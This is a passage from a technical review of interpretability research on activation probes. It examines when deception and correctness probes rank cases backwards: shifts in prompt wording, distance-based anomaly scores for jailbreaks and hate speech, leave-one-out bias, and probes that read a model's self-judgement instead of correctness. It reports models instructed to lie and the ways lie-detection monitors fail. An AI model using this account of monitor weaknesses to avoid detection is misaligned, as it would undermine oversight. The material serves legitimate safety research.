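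Whether a probe ranks backwards can also depend on the wording of the instructions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of a prompt telling it to deceive rivals, and trained a new probe on the ally cases for each version. The new probes' AUROCs on rival cases ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a fixed probe trained on one reference prompt ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same rival cases the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986.

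The model's behavior didn't explain the difference, since two prompts produced almost the same rate of lying, about 80%, but their newly trained probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Comparing newly trained probes across prompts can therefore make it look as if the model's representation has reversed when much of the change is in the probe. Keeping one probe fixed isn't always safer. Some fixed probes fell as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu moved them to a task where the model had to work out the bit for itself.

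### A distance score that never saw a label

A detector can also rank texts backwards without having learned a misleading cue. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a detector fitted only on normal texts. It uses nine numbers to summarize how a text's activations change from layer to layer, and scores the text as more anomalous the farther these numbers are from the normal average. With anomalous texts as the positive class, the AUROC on held-out texts of similar length was 0.742 for spam and 0.657 for jailbreaks, but 0.457 for toxic conversations and 0.444 for hate speech.

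The nine numbers did contain useful information, since a linear classifier trained on them with labelled examples scored 0.656 on the toxic conversations and 0.644 on the hate speech. The method failed because it assumed that anomalous texts lie farther from the normal reference. A group's average squared distance from that reference is the squared distance of the group's center plus the group's spread around its center. Compared with normal texts, hate speech had a squared center distance 0.38 higher but a spread 2.08 lower. Hate speech formed a tight cluster slightly off center, while normal texts were scattered widely, so many of them lay farther out.

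Saghir tested this explanation by stretching or shrinking each anomalous group around its own center until its spread matched that of normal texts. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic conversations. For spam, which had a wider spread than normal texts, it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment explains the reversal, but it can't be used to fix a detector in deployment because it requires knowing which texts are anomalous.

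### When flipping the sign is legitimate

A developer can flip a score if labelled cases from the new setting show that it is reversed and the reversal will persist in use. Saghir chose the sign for each task on separate labelled data. All four choices were right on held-out texts, and the average AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.625. Saghir calls the result semi-supervised, because a detector meant to need only normal texts now also needs labelled anomalies. On toxic conversations, flipping gave an AUROC of only 0.543, compared with 0.656 for the classifier trained on the same features, so a developer with enough labels may do better to retrain.

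Weaker reversals take more labels to detect. For a useless score tested on n cases of each class, the standard error of AUROC is about 1/√(6n). An AUROC of 0.28 is two standard errors below 0.5 with 14 cases of each class, but an AUROC of 0.457 is that far below only with about 360 of each.

The labels used to choose the sign must be separate from those used to report the result. Otherwise the reported AUROC can never be below 0.5, even for a useless score. With 14 cases of each class, a useless score would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 after such a choice. Methods that find a truth direction without labels face this problem because they don't determine which end of the direction means "true". *How well do truth probes generalise* compares such methods with supervised ones and discloses that it used labels to choose the sign.

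A sign chosen using labels from one setting may be wrong in another. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe's developers had reversed its direction because that worked better in their own experiments. When von Klinski and colleagues tested it, its AUROC ranged from 0.000 on persona belief to 0.956 on compliance. Flipping it again would change those scores to 1.000 and 0.044. Flipping Jayabahu's probe would raise its AUROC on rival cases from 0.080 to 0.920 but make it wrong about every held-out ally case. Neither sign works for a system that has to handle both kinds of case.

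### How leave-one-out testing creates a reversal

Some below-chance scores come from the test procedure and would appear even in random data. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains a model on all cases but one, tests it on the remaining case, and repeats this for every case. Suppose a dataset has 50 true and 50 false statements. Holding out a true statement leaves 49 true and 50 false, so a rule that predicts the more common class predicts "false". Holding out a false statement leaves more true ones, so the rule predicts "true". The rule is wrong all 100 times, which gives an accuracy of 0%.

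Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, proved that this tilt occurs at every class balance. With N cases and a base rate of π, the share of positives in the training set is

- (Nπ − 1)/(N − 1) when the held-out case is positive
- Nπ/(N − 1) when it is negative.

A model that outputs this share scores every positive case slightly lower than every negative one, so its AUROC is 0.

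The bias affects real models more when their predictions stay close to the training average. On random data, where the correct AUROC is 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 and random forests 0.48. Regularization made the bias worse because it shrinks a model's weights, which pulls its predictions towards that average. Logistic regression scored 0 with strong regularization and 0.48 with the weakest. Many probes are regularized logistic regressions, so they are vulnerable to this bias when researchers test them this way on a small dataset.

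As a remedy, Austin and colleagues propose removing one more case from each training set, chosen at random from the class opposite to the held-out case. Every training set then has the same class balance, and logistic regression on random data scores about 0.5. Holding out groups of cases also works if every group has exactly the same class mix.

Holding out each dataset in turn and pooling the scores can cause a similar reversal. Holding out a dataset with many positives leaves fewer in the training set, which tends to lower the held-out dataset's scores. A probe trained once and applied to a separate dataset can't have this problem.

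### The order in which to check

The simplest explanations should come first, because a mistake in the labels or the test would make a search for hidden features pointless.

1. Check the metric. If the low figure is plain accuracy, calculate AUROC and balanced accuracy, since a change in the base rate may be the whole explanation.
2. Check the label coding and the direction of the score. Truth datasets often code true statements as 1, while deception datasets often code lies as 1. Confusing the two turns an AUROC of 0.94 into 0.06. Reading a few of the highest-scoring cases usually reveals the mistake.
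3. Check the sample size. In one of Saghir's comparisons, only 14 texts of each class remained after matching by length, and the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.38 to 0.80. When researchers test many transfers, about half of the useless ones will fall below 0.5 by chance.
4. Check the test procedure. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole test, including training, several times. The average AUROC should be close to 0.5, and a clearly lower value points to a fault such as the leave-one-out bias.
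5. Look for a feature that has changed sides. A wording classifier moved between the same datasets can reveal cues in the text. For other features, test cases must set truth against the suspected feature, as the compliance test does.

If the last check finds such a feature, retraining the probe on data where the feature accompanies true answers in some cases and false answers in others should reduce the probe's reliance on it, though the probe may still rely on other features. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the likelihood, persona-belief and compliance tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

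## Does a correctness probe read correctness or the model's opinion of its answer?

Language models tend to endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones. A correctness probe can therefore do well on its training data by detecting the model's opinion of its answer (its self-judgement) instead of whether the answer is right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested for this by collecting answers where the model's self-judgement was wrong.

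### Four groups of answers and two directions

Lu used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two kinds of question: mathematics problems, and questions about which actor played a given film role. Each model answered every question eight times. If it gave both right and wrong answers, Lu kept one of each and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer was correct. A pair stayed in the study only if the model put at least 70% probability on "yes" or on "no" for both answers. This gives four groups:

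| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | A | B |
| Answer wrong | C | D |

Lu recorded activations at the last token of each answer, before asking for the model's opinion. With μ as a group's average activation, the two directions are

self-judgement direction = [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)]/2

correctness direction = [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)]/2.

The first difference compares endorsed answers with rejected ones while holding correctness fixed, and the second compares right answers with wrong ones while holding the model's opinion fixed. Their sum is μA − μD, so a probe trained only on answers where correctness and opinion agree combines the two.

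In groups B and C, the correctness and self-judgement labels are always opposite. A direction that tracks correctness should rank B above C, and one that tracks self-judgement should do the reverse. An AUROC of 0.3 for correctness across these two groups is therefore an AUROC of 0.7 for self-judgement.

### Both directions follow the model's opinion

Lu computed the directions on one subject and applied them unchanged to disagreement cases from the other. The table gives each direction's AUROC for the label in its name, averaged over the middle and later layers.

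| | Self-judgement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The same pattern appeared on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For these, Lu inserted each answer option as if the model had chosen it. In 16 tests, the self-judgement direction scored between 0.544 and 0.823. The correctness direction scored between 0.206 and 0.487, and 11 of its 16 confidence intervals were entirely below 0.5.

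An ordinary correctness probe has the same fault. Lu built one without the self-judgement labels by subtracting the average activation of wrong answers from that of right ones, as Marks and Tegmark did for true and false statements. On the disagreement cases, the probe's AUROC for correctness was between 0.126 and 0.433 in all eight transfers, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

The fault isn't mainly one of transfer. On new questions from the same subject, the correctness direction was still below 0.5 in seven of eight tests. Averaging over the groups doesn't fully separate the two signals, and Lu's model of the activations shows why. Suppose correctness shifts an activation by ±αv and endorsement shifts it by ±βu, where v and u are directions. The correctness direction is then 2αv, and the average difference between groups B and C is 2αv − 2βu. Along the correctness direction, B therefore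 exceeds C by

4α²|v|² − 4αβ(v·u).

This is negative if v and u overlap and the endorsement effect is large enough. A method that allows for overlapping signals, such as logistic regression, might do better, but Lu tested only differences between averages.

The correctness direction does contain some information about correctness. In an analysis of all four groups that compared answers to the same question and held self-judgement fixed, right answers scored higher along it on average. This was true in all eight transfers, but the effect of self-judgement was two to four times as large. In the disagreement cases the two effects oppose each other, so self-judgement determines which answers score higher on average.

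Lu's main summary figure is the self-judgement direction's AUROC for self-judgement minus the correctness direction's AUROC for correctness. This figure can be positive even if the two directions are identical. If both scored 0.7 for self-judgement and 0.3 for correctness, it would be 0.4. For Qwen2.5-14B, the correctness direction predicted self-judgement slightly better than the self-judgement direction did in both transfers.

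### Controls and limits

The summary figure is still useful for checking other explanations of why the scores follow the model's opinion. It stayed positive in all eight transfers between maths and films after Lu adjusted the scores for the answer's length and the probability the model gave it. Random directions, and directions fitted to shuffled labels, gave averages close to zero. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, 15 of the 16 values stayed positive after Lu adjusted for the answer's letter and probability. When Lu asked for the verdict as an arbitrary letter, X or Y, instead of "yes" or "no", all 16 stayed positive, though four confidence intervals then included zero.

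The study can't show how common disagreements are in ordinary use, because Lu excluded weak opinions and, for maths and films, every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. Of OLMo's 1,584 pairs of maths answers, only 362 remained. The design also fixes the base rate in these samples at 50%. Some tests had very few cases of one kind, such as Llama's 13 correct but rejected answers on MMLU.

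The models' opinions only weakly predicted correctness in these samples. Their balanced accuracy, calculated from Lu's group sizes, was between 55% and 75%. Models probably judge their answers more accurately on the easy questions that Lu left out.

### When the mix of answers changes

Suppose one probe accepts exactly the answers the model endorses. Another accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whether or not the model endorses them. The table compares them on the original mix of answers and on two mixes with a lower base rate.

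| | Original mix | Only the base rate falls | Confident errors also increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and endorsed | 81% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct but rejected | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong but endorsed | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| Wrong and rejected | 8% | 32% | 12% |
| AUROC, self-judgement probe | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, correctness probe | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision, self-judgement probe | 97.6% | 87.1% | 65.9% |
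| Precision, correctness probe | 97.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

In the first two mixes, the probes have the same TPR and FPR, so every metric built from these rates and π is the same for both probes. The second mix is label shift, because the model still endorses 20% of its wrong answers. In the third mix, it endorses 70% of them. A developer who relied on self-judgement and corrected only for the new base rate would expect 12.9% of accepted answers in the third mix to be wrong, but 34.1% would be.

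Scoring the probes on the disagreement cases alone would have revealed the difference in the original mix. On those cases, the self-judgement probe has an AUROC of 0 for correctness, while the other probe still has 0.85. But the disagreement cases have little effect on the overall score. In the original mix, only 2% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer contain a right answer the model rejects and a wrong one it endorses. In 72% of pairs, the model endorses the right answer and rejects the wrong one. In the other 26%, it has the same opinion of both, so the self-judgement probe ties them. Its overall AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85.

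In the third mix, 7% of pairs are reversed, 27% are correctly ordered and 66% are tied. Most of the loss comes from pairs in which the model endorses both answers. In Lu's maths and film samples, the fully reversed pairs would make up 5% to 18% of all pairs. A probe can therefore rank disagreement cases badly backwards and still have an AUROC well above 0.5 over the full set of answers.

### Evidence that correctness probes transfer

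Several studies have found probes that rank answers usefully on new datasets. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer correctly from its activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. They trained probes for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The probes transferred to three sets of questions, about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where their AUROCs were 4 to 22 points higher than those of the best baseline, which was either the model's stated confidence or a predictor that used only the text of the question.

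The same probes stayed near chance on GSM8K's math word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate in the activations. Their results on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" complicate this explanation, because the probes beat the best baseline by 28 to 39 points on those. The failure is more specific to problems that need several steps of reasoning than to arithmetic in general.

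These results are compatible with a probe that reads the model's opinion. When models answered "I don't know" unprompted, their probe scores tended to be low, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also captures confidence. But the probe reads the activations before the model answers, so it can reflect only the model's chances of answering the question correctly, whereas the self-judgement in Lu's work is about a particular answer.

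In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove misleading cues through the training labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a small neural network to predict whether that word was the right verdict. The four combinations of correct or wrong answer with "True" or "False" appeared equally often, so neither the answer's length nor the added word can predict the label on its own. The table gives AUROCs for probes trained on TriviaQA and applied to HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects.

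| | Four-class, HaluEval | Conventional, HaluEval | Four-class, PopQA | Conventional, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.678 | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.585 |

The four-class probes transferred better than conventional ones in five of six settings. The reason may be where they read rather than their labels, since the conventional probes read the end of the answer and the four-class probes read the added word.

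Balancing the classes also doesn't stop a non-linear probe from combining a cue with the added word. Suppose short answers are correct 70% of the time and long ones 30%. A probe that expects "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones would be right 70% of the time without detecting correctness. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The model's judgement of its own answer could also be such a cue, so their design doesn't separate that judgement from correctness.

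Correctness probes can transfer between math datasets despite a large change in the base rate. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate, after every token of a solution, how likely the final answer was to be right. Their system abandons a solution once the estimate falls below a threshold. The two models they tested solved 87% and 88% of GSM8K problems, but 16% and 43% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench. Probes trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as probes trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K was slightly worse, but still better than every baseline.

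Davidov and colleagues compared methods by the accuracy of the answers kept at each abstention rate. At a fixed rate, this accuracy depends only on how the probe ranks solutions. The results therefore suggest that the ranking transfers to the harder problems, but they don't show that the scores are correct probabilities there. The probe could also benefit from a cue unrelated to the model's opinion, because wrong solutions tend to be longer and a probe that checks every token gets more chances to stop them.

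### Margin over the target's majority class

AUROC can hide a threshold that no longer works, so a stricter test is whether a transferred probe beats a constant rule on the new data. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) subtracted the share of the larger class in the target dataset from the probe's accuracy. This resembles lift over "always correct", except that the constant rule is "always wrong" when wrong answers are more common. The probes used activations from before the answer, and Kazei applied them unchanged across PopQA, TriviaQA and ConfabQA, a new set of 784 factual questions.

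| | Average margin, same dataset | Average margin, transferred | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 points | +15.2 points | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 points | −7.0 points | −54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 points | −1.2 points | −14% |

The probe kept its old threshold, so its margin could be negative even if it still ranked answers well, as with the readiness probe for video models. Gemma's probe did worst when moved from ConfabQA to PopQA, where its accuracy was 38.3% and the larger class made up 80.2% of answers. Even a perfect ranking would give 38.3% if the old threshold put 77% of the larger class on the wrong side. The AUROCs of the transferred probes would show how much of Gemma's loss a new threshold could recover.

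The probe's success on Llama also has more than one explanation. Kazei counted refusals as incorrect, and they make up at least 87% of Llama's incorrect responses on ConfabQA. A probe that predicts refusals, which often express the model's low opinion of its own knowledge, would do well there. On PopQA and TriviaQA, dropping refusals left about 83% of the probe's advantage over predictions from the question's text, so refusals explain only a small part of that advantage. But these probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage depends on refusals when a probe is transferred to a different dataset.

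### Do a model's own activations add anything?

A third possibility is that the probe detects whether a question is hard for most models, rather than something about the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted each model's correctness from its own activations and from another model's activations on the same question. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so predicting one model's success also helps predict the other's.

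Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. This selects for disagreement between the two models, not between a model's opinion and the truth. A model's own activations now had a small advantage on factual questions but none in mathematics. When the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on two factual datasets and was less consistent on a third.

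Even this small advantage may be overstated. On the full data, signs that the other model will succeed usually mean that the target model will too, so a probe trained on that data gives them positive weight. On the selected questions, those signs always point the wrong way, which handicaps the probe. But this handicap exists only if activations contain something specific to the model that produced them. The result from Ashuach and colleagues is therefore evidence of some model-specific information about factual questions, but it doesn't show how much that information would improve a gate, or whether it concerns correctness or the model's confidence.

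### Which findings conflict

Lu's below-chance scores are compatible with the successful transfers because Lu measured ranking only on answers where correctness and self-judgement disagree, whereas the transfer studies measured it on all answers. Bhandari and colleagues' four-class probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 on new datasets. In Lu's maths and film samples, the model's yes-or-no opinion of its answer would by itself predict correctness with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.75. The four-class probes could therefore have achieved their scores by reading self-judgement, but this comparison doesn't show that they did, because the models and questions differ.

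Kazei's probes could also have ranked answers usefully even where their accuracy fell below the majority rule. When Kazei moved Gemma's probe from TriviaQA to PopQA, its accuracy was 33.5 points below that rule. Bhandari and colleagues made the same transfer with the same model and measured AUROCs of 0.653 and 0.541, though their probes read activations after the answer.

The findings on mathematics are harder to reconcile. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probes failed on GSM8K, but Lu's self-judgement direction transferred from film questions to maths problems, 61% of which came from GSM8K. One possible reason is that the model's opinion of its answer transfers but only weakly predicts whether a long calculation is right. Another is that Lu read the activations after the answer, when the model had already worked through the problem. Testing both probes at the same position, against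 both correctness and the model's self-judgement, would help to decide between these explanations.

Bhandari and colleagues and Lu disagree about what the successful probes detect. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models encode a transferable signal of correctness, while Lu finds that the part that transfers most reliably follows self-judgement. A direct test would measure a transferred probe's AUROC only among answers the model endorses. In the worked example, the self-judgement probe would score 0.5 on this test and the correctness probe 0.85. With real probes, the test should also account for how strongly the model endorses each answer, since a probe could rank the answers that way.
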